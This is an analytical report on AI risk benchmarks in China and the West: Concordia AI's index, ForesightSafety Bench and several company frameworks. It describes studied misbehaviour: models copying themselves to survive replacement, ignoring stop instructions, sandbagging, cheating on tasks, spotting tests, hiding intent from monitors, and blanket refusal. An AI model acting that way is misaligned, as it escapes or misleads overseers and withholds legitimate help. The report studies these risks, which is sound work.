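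A model's index should therefore depend heavily on whether the model is open-weight. Tse and colleagues, five of whom work at Concordia AI, write that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. For an open-weight model, w should be close to zero if the concern is a skilled attacker. If A is open-weight and B is closed, a fair comparison might be 80 for A and 30 for B, whereas the same test scores with full credit gave 8 for A and 30 for B.

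Closed models don't deserve full credit either. Some developers let customers retrain a closed model through an online service, and Tse and colleagues note that this can also override its safeguards. But the developer can at least watch for abuse and close the customer's account.

This affects how to read one of the platform's first findings, that open-weight and proprietary models scored about the same on both capability and safety, except in biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower. The most capable models, though, were mostly proprietary. If an open-weight model and a proprietary model have the same scores, the open-weight model poses the greater misuse risk.

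### What rose in the first year

The platform's first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the preceding year, the highest Risk Index rose 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control.

These figures track the highest index that any model has reached so far, which can't fall even if every new model is safer than the last. The rises show that at least one new model set a record in each domain, but they don't show how the typical model changed. A maximum also tends to rise as an evaluator tests more models. If scores followed a bell curve that never changed, the highest of 20 would be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 50 about 2.2.

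The percentage increases are also hard to compare across domains. A rise from 10 to 15 is 50%, while a rise from 60 to 70 is only 17%, even though it is twice as many points and ends much higher. The loss-of-control index grew faster than the chemical weapons index, but that doesn't mean loss of control has become the bigger danger.

The capability results are easier to interpret, especially in biology, where several tests have a human baseline. On BioLP-Bench, four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, outperformed experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols, the skill that the Shanghai laboratory singled out as a possible barrier to weapons development. Two models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, beat experts on cloning experiments. GPT-5 scored 71.5 on questions about DNA and protein sequences, against 79 for humans. None of these comparisons measures how much a model helps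 a beginner.

Results changed more slowly in chemistry. Scores on WMDP-Chem, which tests knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, rose slightly over the year and varied little between models. Refusal rates for harmful chemical questions hardly improved.

British government tests also show capabilities rising. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts on laboratory troubleshooting, and that in 2025 they began to complete cyber tasks that typically require ten or more years of experience. The rise in the platform's capability scores is therefore unlikely to come only from its choice of tests. The British results don't validate the Risk Index itself, because it also depends on the safety scores and the weighting.

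### Refusals, jailbreaks and honesty

The first report found weak safeguards in many models. The table shows how many models did well or badly on five tests.

| Test | What it measures | Good results | Poor results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusal of harmful biological questions | 40% of models refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than half |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusal of harmful biological questions | 15% refused more than 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
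| SOSBench-Chem | Refusal of harmful chemical questions | 30% refused more than 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
| StrongReject | Resistance to 31 jailbreak methods | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

SciKnowEval and SOSBench-Bio both measure how often models refuse harmful biology questions, but 40% of models refused more than 80% of the questions on SciKnowEval, compared with 15% on SOSBench-Bio. Some of SciKnowEval's questions may be more obviously dangerous, or the two tests may define harmful questions differently. Either way, an evaluator who used only SciKnowEval would report far better biological safeguards than one who used only SOSBench-Bio, even if both tested the same models.

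Scoring models by refusal rate can also reward blanket refusal. A model that declines every biology question would score 100% on these tests but be useless to a medical student. To detect this, an evaluator would need to include harmless questions on the same subjects and count how many the model answers.

MASK is a propensity test that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally, to distinguish lies from honest mistakes. Concordia AI uses honesty as an early-warning sign for loss of control because a dishonest model might mislead people about its abilities, actions and intentions. This is reasonable, but the connection is indirect. Whether a model lies when told to play a salesman doesn't determine whether it will stop work when its operator asks.

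Loss of control also requires capability. UK AISI reports that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. A dishonest model that can work alone for an hour is more dangerous than one that can only chat. Combining honesty with capability therefore makes sense here, even though honesty captures only part of the danger.

### GPT, Claude, Grok and the Chinese families

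The sharpest differences in the first report were between model families, and they didn't split by country. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude had consistently low risk indices in all four domains, and were the only families that always scored above 80 against jailbreaks. But loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, from the American company xAI. Among Chinese models, biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan, while risk in cyber offence, biology and chemistry rose early and then fell for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax.

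An American index produced a similar result for Claude. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, reports in *AI Safety Newsletter #66* that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score on the center's own risk index, and calls it the safest frontier model at the time. Opus 4.5 also had high coding scores, so its low risk score probably reflects good behaviour more than a lack of ability.

The fall in the DeepSeek and Qwen indices is good news for people who use these models through the developer's own service, but it may mean very little for people worried about misuse of the downloaded versions. Suppose a new version of an open-weight model has a capability score of 70, up from 60, and a safety score of 80, up from 40. Its risk index falls from 36 to 14 with full credit for safeguards, but rises from 60 to 70 with the safeguards removed. The developer could truthfully report a large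 improvement while releasing a model that is more dangerous in the hands of anyone able to modify it.

Reasoning models scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety. They also made up most of what Concordia AI calls the Risk Pareto Frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe.

The frontier's advantage over the index is that it needs no weighting. Models A and B above are both on it, since A is more capable and B is less safe. A third model with a capability of 45 and a safety score of 60 would be off it, because B is both more capable and less safe. No choice of w can make the third model riskier than B, as long as the evaluator treats them alike. But the frontier doesn't show whether A or B is the greater worry, which is what a buyer or regulator is most likely to ask. It also treats safety scores as equally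 durable in open and closed models, so it doesn't solve the problem of retraining.

### Misuse and loss of control drift apart

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated.

One likely reason is that refusals are easier to train. A developer can collect harmful requests, teach the model to decline them, and measure the result the same day. Honesty under pressure is harder to define and may conflict with other things developers want, such as a model that stays in character or agrees with its user. Misuse also involves an obvious wrongdoer and can embarrass a company quickly, so developers tend to address it first.

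A model's risk index can rise even when its safety score stays the same. If the safety score stays at 60 while capability rises from 50 to 70, the index with full credit rises 40%, from 20 to 28.

The loss-of-control scores may also overstate how safe the models are. Tse and colleagues write that frontier models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They also warn that a model could form a harmful intention in its internal reasoning while its visible answers remain compliant, and recommend that developers disclose whether their monitoring covers the whole chain of reasoning or only the final output. An outside evaluator who sees only the answers could give such a model a good score for honesty. If newer models are better at recognising tests, scores could stay flat over time even as the models become less safe.

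### The jump in version 2.0

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the headline of its 12 August update, it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a "key threshold".

That is a much steeper increase than before. The fastest-growing index in the first report rose 50% in a year, and at that pace it would have grown by about 31% in the eight months between the two launches. Even a doubling would mean that progress had accelerated sharply or that the new version measured something different. Both are plausible, since UK AISI's results show that models had been gaining dangerous skills quickly, and a new version of an index is a natural time to change its tests, scale or weights.

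The headline doesn't show how much of the rise came from better models and how much from changed methods, and nobody can tell from the size of the jump alone. Running old models through the new version would separate the two. For example, the same model might have an index of 20 under version 1 and 50 under version 2. If the riskiest new model gets 75, the published line rises from 20 to 75, a factor of 3.75. But the change of method accounts for a factor of 2.5, and the models became only 1.5 times riskier.

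Harder tests can also produce a large multiple, even when the formula doesn't exaggerate the change. If an old model solves 5 of 100 very difficult tasks and a new one solves 30, the score has risen sixfold. On an easy test, the same two models might score 90 and 98, a rise of 9%. Both results would be correct, so a "severalfold" increase reflects where the models fall on the test's scale as much as how much more harm they could do.

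The weight on safeguards can have an even larger effect. Model A's index rises from 8 to 80 when the evaluator stops giving it credit for refusals. If version 2.0 had stopped giving open-weight models this credit, as Concordia AI's later guidance with Zhipu would justify, their indices could have risen severalfold even though the models had not changed. The increase would have corrected the old figures.

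The meaning of the "key threshold" matters even more, and the headline doesn't define it. It could be a fixed value on the index, human-expert performance on some dangerous task, or one of the yellow lines in the Shanghai framework. A fixed value would mean little without a reason for choosing it. Expert-level performance would be more informative, but several models had already reached it on some biology tests in 2025. A yellow line would have the clearest consequences, because the framework ties it to controls on release. Without a definition, the news that several models crossed the threshold justifies looking at their individual test results, but not holding back a release.

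### Leaked questions

The platform's tests include well-known public benchmarks, whose questions can end up in training data. A model may then reproduce a memorized answer without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

A leak makes a model look more dangerous than it is on capability tests but safer than it is on safeguard tests, because the model may have learned to refuse those particular requests and still answer similar ones. These errors don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a model's true scores are 50 for capability and 60 for safety, which gives a risk of 20 with full credit for safeguards. If leaks raise the measured scores to 60 and 75, the calculated risk falls to 15, even though the model looks more capable.

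Leaks can also distort a comparison between countries, even when every model is given the same test, if developers in one country filter test questions out of their training data more carefully than developers in another.

Public tests still have the advantage that other laboratories can repeat them. A private set of questions would be harder to leak, but outsiders would have to trust Concordia AI's account of its contents. A sensible compromise would be to keep the public tests, add a private set on the same skills, and publish the gap between each model's two scores. A large gap would suggest that the model had seen the public questions.

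Tests also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. The best score on CyberSecEval2's exploitation test had reached 91.7, so a model twice as good at finding real flaws could gain at most 8.3 points. Concordia AI has to replace such tests to keep measuring progress, but each replacement makes the trend harder to follow. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest their models whenever the training data, tools or release mode change materially. Similarly, whenever an index's tests change, the evaluator should run some of the old models again.

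### What one number hides

Concordia AI avoids the crudest version of this problem by giving each domain its own index and reporting capability and safety separately. The separate results show that Grok's increase was in loss of control and Hunyuan's was in biology, which a single grade for each model would have hidden.

Averaging remains a problem within each domain. If one model scores 88 on cyber knowledge and 10 on security puzzles, and another scores 58 and 40, both average 49. The second is probably more useful to someone trying to break into a network, because it can apply what it knows. An average gives a point of textbook knowledge the same weight as a point of practical skill, which few security experts would accept. A better index would give most weight to the skills that an attacker lacks and can't easily get elsewhere.

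The guidance that Concordia AI wrote with Zhipu partly answers this objection, since it calls for comparing each new model with existing ones and for testing modified versions. Tse and colleagues admit that most current evaluations don't make the comparison systematically. Both kinds of test would be expensive to run for 15 developers every quarter, and outsiders can't fully test modified versions of a closed model because they don't have its parameters.

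### An evaluator that also gives advice

Brian Tse of Concordia AI sits on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, alongside the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and two leading members of China's safety network, Xue Lan and Andrew Yao. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng is a named contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Concordia AI also runs a safety forum at the conference where it launched version 2.0.

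One worry is national bias, since a Chinese organisation that depends on good relations at home might rate Chinese companies too leniently. The first report is fairly strong evidence against this, because it rated two American model families as the lowest risk and named Chinese families whose risk had risen. It was more open in this respect than CAICT.

It is harder to dismiss the worry that Concordia AI, which urges governments to take frontier risks seriously, has an interest in measures that make those risks look large. A cumulative maximum, which can never fall, and a headline about a severalfold rise both serve that interest, even if Concordia AI chose them for good technical reasons. Its work with Zhipu could create the opposite conflict of interest, because Zhipu develops the kind of model that the platform is meant to assess.

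Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise. Its dual role in testing models and advising on policy can fairly be defended, since few people understand both and many Western evaluators also advise governments. It uses other people's benchmarks, which limits how far it could tilt the results, though it still chooses and weights them. Anyone who doubts those choices can check part of the work by repeating the public tests on the open-weight models and recalculating the index with different weights.

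## What does the Beijing benchmark with 94 risk dimensions measure?

ForesightSafety Bench, released in February 2026, mostly measures what models write in response to risky requests or scenarios. It covers subjects ranging from hate speech to AI systems that copy themselves, far more than CAICT's benchmark or Concordia AI's index, but it often has only ten to thirty questions on each. Its scores roughly indicate how readily a model goes along with something dangerous, though they are a poor measure of whether the model could do it.

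The benchmark, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), comes from researchers at Beijing institutions including Beijing-AISI, the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Zeng Yi, one of the paper's two corresponding authors, directs both Beijing-AISI and the key laboratory, according to RAI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*. The city announced the key laboratory as part of a "matrix" of AI safety bodies, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*.

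Liu Chao Lab reports that Beijing's bureau of economy and information technology supervises Beijing-AISI. The bureau and the city's science and technology commission both helped fund ForesightSafety Bench, so the benchmark is a city-backed research project, though not an official test.

### Twenty pillars

Tong and colleagues divide AI risk into three layers, 20 "pillars" and 94 dimensions. (Their conclusion gives 22 pillars, which is probably a slip.)

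| Layer | Pillars | Dimensions | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental: content | 6 | 30 | Privacy, crime, misinformation, physical and psychological harm, hate, sexual content |
| Fundamental: agents | 1 | 5 | Cheating on tasks, errors that are hard to supervise, ignoring interruption, harmful side effects, manipulated inputs |
| Extended | 5 | 35 | Robots, science, social behaviour, environment, catastrophic and existential risk |
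| Industrial | 8 | 24 | Education, employment, public services, media, infrastructure, finance, health, law |

The catastrophic pillar has seven dimensions: power-seeking and loss of control, self-replication, drifting goals, unintended autonomy, help with mass harm (including CBRN), autonomous weapons, and loss of human agency, meaning that people depend too heavily on AI.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 446*, saw a "surprising overlap between East and West on AI safety issues" in the benchmark. Some of that overlap arises because the agent dimensions follow a scheme that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2017, and many of the questions come from Western datasets.

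### Where the questions come from, and who marks them

The team got its questions in three ways. For subjects without a good existing test, researchers wrote starting examples, used a model to generate more scenarios from them, and checked the results by hand. For some hidden behaviours, they altered an ordinary knowledge test. To test for sycophancy, for example, they added a line saying the user believed a wrong answer, then checked whether the tested model agreed. For familiar harms, they took questions from published safety benchmarks and used a model to sort them into the new categories.

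A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, marks most of the answers, using instructions written for each dimension to decide whether an answer is a violation. The score is the share of answers that are violations, so lower is safer. For hidden behaviours such as deliberate underperformance, the team compares a model's behaviour in a neutral setting with its behaviour when it has a reason to underperform.

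GPT-4o is also one of the 22 models under test, so it grades its own answers. It showed no obvious favouritism in the catastrophic-risk results, where it gave itself one of the worst averages. A bigger worry is that it may not be able to judge these subjects. Tong and colleagues chose it because earlier work had found that it agrees well with human experts on safety, but they report no check of their own on questions about subjects such as self-replication.

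The team apparently calculates the overall figure by averaging the 20 pillars equally, using the results without jailbreaks. This reproduces the 23.3% they report for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of DeepSeek's model tuned for long reasoning. Fourteen of the pillars concern content or industry, where most models do well, and only one concerns catastrophic risk. A model with violation rates of 2% on 19 pillars and 100% on catastrophic risk would average 6.9% and look safer than a model with 10% on every pillar.

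This affects one of the paper's main conclusions. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B and Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4.5 both average 10.5%, and Tong and colleagues infer that governments should stop using "open vs. closed" as the primary risk criterion. But on catastrophic risks alone, Qwen averages 57% and Claude 18%. The comparison also treats each model's refusals as fixed, although anyone can train Qwen not to refuse.

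### Self-replication, from definition to score

Self-replication, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory also tested in 2025, shows how the catastrophic pillar works.

1. **Definition.** Tong and colleagues set out to test a system's "capability and intent" to make unauthorised, working copies of itself on other computers in order to survive.
2. **Item.** The model gets a scenario and a question about it. An invented example would be to tell the model that its operator is about to replace it, and ask what it would do next.
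3. **Judgment.** GPT-4o reads the reply and decides whether it is unsafe. The paper's appendix prints marking instructions for the social, science and robot tests, but none for catastrophic risks, so a reader can't tell whether describing a plan to copy oneself counts the same as endorsing it.
4. **Score.** The score is the share of unsafe replies. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 3.33%, which implies 30 questions.

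DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe replies 83% of the time (25 out of 30). The rate was 100% for GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8, and 0% for xAI's Grok 4.

No model had to copy anything to get these scores. A model can describe an escape it cannot carry out, and a model that gives a reassuring answer might still be able to copy itself if someone gave it the tools and told it to. The test therefore gives some evidence of intent, or at least of what a model is willing to write, but almost none of capability. Two earlier benchmarks that Tong and colleagues cite, SOCK and RepliBench, examine replication in controlled computing environments, which makes them much closer to capability tests.

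This objection applies less to some of the other pillars. For harmful side effects, the team borrowed a benchmark in which agents use tools in simulated operating systems and databases, so evaluators can see what a model does as well as what it says. The mass-harm questions could also reveal dangerous knowledge if a model answers them in full. If it refuses, evaluators can't tell what it knows, as in any safeguard test.

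### Strong on content, weak elsewhere

Without jailbreaks, 17 of the 18 models with published content scores had violation rates below 5%, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had a rate of 11.7%. The rates varied much more with jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0.3% and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 0.7%, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to 30%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 33% and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to 45%.

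The table gives violation rates in per cent for five models that have scores in all these areas.

| Area | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content, with jailbreaks | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 9.6 | 45.3 |
| Industry, with jailbreaks | 0.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 13.4 | 39.0 |
| Science, with jailbreaks | 1.6 | 20.4 | 6.2 | 21.8 | 55.3 |
| Ignoring interruption | 5 | 51 | 9 (printed as 0.09) | 33 | 100 |
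| Robots | 69.4 | 11.8 | 57.5 | 58.7 | 65.5 |
| Social behaviour | 22.0 | 60.6 | 51.0 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| Catastrophic risk | 12.0 | 28.1 | 26.9 | 56.3 | 36.7 |

Of the 22 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate for catastrophic risk but the highest for robots, a difference that a single ranking would hide. The robot test describes a scene and tells the model to do something harmful in it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate on that test, at 9%.

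On catastrophic risk, the ten Chinese models average 52% and the twelve American ones 38%, but the two groups overlap a great deal. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 (15%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the three lowest rates, but Kimi K2.5 comes fourth, ahead of every Google, Meta and xAI model. Doubao's two versions have the highest rates, at 65% and 68%, followed closely by a fast version of Grok 4. The developer seems to matter more than the country, as in Concordia AI's results.

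Tong and colleagues also place the GPT models near the top of their overall ranking. It is unclear how they determined this, because there are no published scores for GPT or Grok on the content and industrial questions, which make up most of the pillars.

The paper argues that safety erodes as reasoning improves, and that catastrophic risks grow faster as models gain autonomy. Speciale's results support the first claim on content safety, where it did far worse than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2. But it did better on catastrophic risk, at 37% against 56%, and on self-replication, at 10% against 83% (lower is safer). Newer models also mostly did better than older ones. OpenAI's rate fell from 61% for GPT-4o to 15% for GPT-5.2, and Moonshot's almost halved between Kimi K2 and K2.5. These models differ in many ways besides autonomy, but their scores don't show the growth in catastrophic risk that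 the paper describes.

### Scores that are hard to take at face value

Several of the most alarming numbers have duller explanations.

The interruption test measures whether a model obeys when a person tells it to stop during a long task. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Speciale failed every time, which Tong and colleagues call dangerous "goal fixation". They may be right, but GPT-5.2 also scored 0% on power-seeking, and a model that never obeys may not have recognised that it was being told to stop, or may have answered in a form that the marking procedure scored wrongly. Published transcripts of the failures would show which explanation is correct.

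To measure errors that are hard to supervise, the team used GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions with four possible answers each. Fourteen of the 21 models with scores have "violation rates" between 74% and 79%. A model that guessed at random would get about 75% wrong. Models this capable don't need to guess on GPQA, so either the score isn't an error rate or something went wrong in the scoring. In any case, a wrong answer to a physics question is weak evidence that a model would mislead its supervisor.

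The social results depend heavily on the instructions given to the models. Tong and colleagues write that models "spontaneously" turn to deception, but according to the marking instructions for psychological manipulation, the model was told to be manipulative. The marking instructions for bluffing reward a model for hiding its weakness "as requested". Fifteen of the 22 models scored 100% on manipulation, which is a real failure of safeguards because they should have refused, but it isn't evidence that they tend to manipulate people unprompted. The feint questions also count a clever decoy plan in a strategic game as a violation, so legitimate strategy advice would score badly.

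On science questions, 13 very different models all had violation rates between 23% and 29% without jailbreaks, and pharmacy questions led to violations more than half the time. Tong and colleagues suggest that ordinary scientific questions can act as accidental jailbreaks. It seems at least as likely that GPT-4o marked some legitimate answers as harmful, because models with such different safeguards would not normally have such similar violation rates.

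Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 25% to 2% when the team added jailbreaks. The five jailbreak templates come from a public collection and date from the early years of ChatGPT, so newer models have probably learned to refuse similar prompts. A low score under these attacks shows resistance to old, well-known tricks. The team also counts all five attempts at each content question separately, so the scores understate how often an attacker who tried all five would succeed.

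### Ten questions per dimension

Tong and colleagues describe "tens of thousands" of data points, which include test results as well as questions. They give the number of questions for only two pillars, 140 for social behaviour and 3,403 for robots. Readers can roughly estimate the number for the other pillars from the steps between possible scores.

| Area | Questions per dimension |
|---|---|
| Content | About 10 |
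| Industry | About 10 |
| Social behaviour | 20, plus a borrowed set on deception |
| Environment | About 20 |
| Catastrophic risk | About 30 to 180 |
| Robots | About 25 to 1,165 |

Ten questions are enough to identify a model that fails badly, but not to distinguish a good model from a very good one. A model that gives an unsafe answer one time in ten has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of a perfect score. Even with 30 questions, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32% to 68%, so many of the gaps between neighbouring models on self-replication are too small to show a real difference.

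The benchmark's breadth is still useful because a wide, shallow test can show which risks need closer testing, and few benchmarks cover robots, environmental damage and loss of control together. Some of the same researchers have since examined science safety in more depth. *SciRisk-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in June, says that existing datasets in that field don't specify the underlying risks in enough detail.

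Tong and colleagues partly acknowledge the limits of testing models with questions. They write that the risks need further study in more complex and realistic settings, and they plan detailed simulations and physical test sites, especially for robots and groups of agents. They don't say which current scores measure ability and which measure willingness. Elsewhere they treat the results as evidence that testers can reliably elicit "dangerous capabilities", but scenario questions can't establish that.

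The ForesightSafety Bench paper also calls for mandatory safety thresholds and a global early-warning system based on benchmarks like this one, but it proposes no values for the thresholds. The interruption result has already reached a policy audience. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which Zeng co-led, cites ForesightSafety Bench as its only source for the statement that some models exceed their permissions or ignore human instructions to stop. The benchmark comes from the institute that Zeng directs.

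## Which hazards do Chinese and Western schemes cover, and which do they leave out?

The Chinese research schemes cover about as many severe hazards as the main Western ones. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the ForesightSafety Bench team have both tested models for self-replication, and the laboratory has also tested for collusion between AI systems. The Western schemes compared here do little more than mention these two hazards. The Chinese alliance and ministry schemes focus much more on content and product safety. Both Chinese and Western schemes include hardly any testing for radiological and nuclear risks.

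### Six Western schemes

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a set of commitments that developers of general-purpose AI can sign to show how they comply with the EU AI Act. All signatories have to assess four risks that the code calls "specified": cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. As CSET notes, they must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

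OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same four categories. OpenAI (2026) released it on 28 May to explain how the company meets the EU code and a California law on frontier AI. It defines three capability tiers for each of cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. OpenAI still bases its own decisions on its older Preparedness Framework, but Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company is rewriting it, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

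Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. Google has also added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, surveyed its members' frameworks in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It found an emerging consensus on three areas: CBRN, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour.

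Like Concordia AI, two American organisations each run a common set of tests on models from many developers. The Center for AI Safety launched its Risk Index in late 2025 with six tests, only one of which concerns a weapons hazard (biology). The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security company Gray Swan, is much larger, with 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas.

### The coverage table

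**T+** means tested with a threshold, **T** means tested, and **N** means only named. A question mark means a broader heading might include the hazard, and a dash means the scheme does not list it separately. The EU code and the company frameworks are sets of rules, so their marks show which tests and thresholds developers have committed to.

| Hazard | CAICT and AIIA | TC260 | Shanghai | Concordia AI | Foresight-Safety | EU code | OpenAI | Google | Frontier Model Forum | Center for AI Safety | Gray Swan |
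|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | T | N | T+ | T | ? | T+ | T+ | T+ | N | – | ? |
| Biological | ? | N | T+ | T | T | T+ | T+ | T+ | N | T | T |
| Chemical | ? | N | T+ | T | T | T+ | T+ | T+ | N | – | T |
| Radiological and nuclear | ? | N | – | – | T | T+ | N | T+ | N | – | – |
| Manipulation | – | N | T+ | – | T | T+ | N | T+ | – | – | T |
| Loss of control and deception | T | N | T+ | T | T | T+ | T+ | T+ | N | T | T |
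| Autonomous AI research | – | N | T+ | – | – | N | T+ | T+ | N | – | – |
| Self-replication | – | N | T+ | – | T | N | N | N | – | – | – |
| Collusion between AIs | – | – | T | – | ? | N | – | – | – | – | – |
| Content and political harms | T | N | – | – | T | N | – | – | – | – | T |
| Privacy and bias | N | N | – | – | T | N | – | – | – | – | T |

Some of these marks are generous. CAICT has a T for loss of control because it asked models about power in 2024, but it has published no results for the loss-of-control item it added in 2026. Its three question marks all come from one heading, "misuse in dangerous domains". Shanghai AI Laboratory's T+ marks combine tests from 2025 and 2026, and they treat AI research and self-replication as part of the laboratory's red line for loss of control.

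The table has no column for the ministry's second benchmark, announced in July 2026, because its developer has published no results. The benchmark's six headings clearly match only the last two rows.

The thresholds marked T+ also differ greatly in force. OpenAI and Google wrote theirs for their own models. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote its thresholds for developers in general, and no developer has publicly adopted them.

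Western thresholds can be vague too. Google's tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness" applies when the company cannot rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls this definition "notably vague" and points out that Google doesn't say which tests would determine whether the level applies. The laboratory's yellow lines have the same problem.

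### Where the Chinese research schemes go further

Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested eight of the first nine hazards in the table, more than any Western scheme covers. Google has thresholds for seven, but none for self-replication or collusion, both of which the laboratory has tested.

Western developers have considered self-replication but haven't set a threshold for it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists it as a "research category", a possible source of severe harm that doesn't yet meet the criteria for regular tracking. Google mentions the risk of a model stealing its own parameters, but only as a reason for better security. EU signatories must consider self-replication as a possible source of loss of control, and "colluding" with other AI systems as a tendency that could lead to systemic risk. They could consider both without running a separate test for either.

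The laboratory's lead in these two rows is useful but easily lost. It left out collusion tests in 2026, and unless it resumes them, no scheme in the table will clearly be testing for collusion.

Google's thresholds cover autonomous AI research directly. One is for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and a higher one is for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 test in this area checked for hidden aims rather than the ability to do research.

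Google can also use evidence that no outside evaluator has. Its staff can see how much its models speed up their own work, and it argues that other groups are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does. Concordia AI could give a model research tasks, but it can't observe what happens inside Google or DeepSeek. This lack of access probably explains why all three cross-developer schemes in the table, Chinese and American, leave the hazard out.

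### Manipulation is still unsettled

Google added a manipulation threshold in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes it as covering models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google still calls the threshold exploratory.

OpenAI names manipulation but has no tiers for it. The company argues that measures such as monitoring after release deal with influence operations better than testing the model beforehand. This is reasonable for a model on OpenAI's servers, where staff can look for a coordinated campaign and close the accounts behind it, but it doesn't work for an open-weight model that a propagandist runs on a private computer. Chinese developers release many of their best models with open weights, so they have more need to test before release, and Shanghai AI Laboratory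 is right to include persuasion among its red lines.

### One label for several dangers

Every scheme in the table at least names loss of control, which makes this look like the area of firmest agreement. The tests behind the marks have much less in common:

- Gray Swan's main published test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate in November 2026 was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen.
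- Concordia AI uses honesty under pressure as a warning sign. The Center for AI Safety uses the same test, MASK, and adds text adventure games in which a model can deceive or harm other characters.
- The ForesightSafety Bench team asks models what they would do in scenarios about power and survival.
- OpenAI's tiers concern ability: how well a model works alone, and whether it can evade the people and systems monitoring it.

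The first three tests mostly measure propensity, while OpenAI's tiers mostly measure capability. A developer would need both to judge the risk, because a model could cheat on a programming task without being able to evade any monitor, or could have the ability to evade monitors and never use it.

### Content belongs to a different list in the West

The company frameworks leave out content, privacy and bias because of how their developers define a frontier risk. The Frontier Model Forum gives four criteria: the model must add something to existing tools, the harm must be severe and large in scale, there must be a credible path to the harm, and the harm must be fast or irreversible. Hate speech or a leaked address would rarely meet all four.

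The Forum also argues that countries generally agree about these extreme risks, whereas culture may influence how people see other AI harms. CAICT puts ordinary and extreme harms into one benchmark, while Google handles ordinary harms through separate policies. A dash in Google's column, such as the one for privacy, therefore doesn't mean that Google ignores the subject.

Some Western schemes extend beyond catastrophic risks. Gray Swan also tests data protection, harmful content and bias. EU signatories must consider privacy, discrimination and illegal or hateful content when they look for further systemic risks.

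The schemes in the content row also differ on what counts as harm. Chinese rules aim largely to prevent politically sensitive output, while the EU code includes risks to freedom of expression and information among its examples. Adding more questions to either side's tests would not resolve this difference, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss a political scandal might do well on a Chinese content test, while a European assessor could count the same refusal against it.

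### Who tests radiological and nuclear risk?

Western schemes cover more than Chinese ones on paper. EU signatories must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks as a whole, and Google's CBRN threshold includes radiological and nuclear threats. But Google has one threshold for all four kinds of weapon, so a model could reach it through biology alone. Google doesn't state in its framework how much of the testing concerns the other three.

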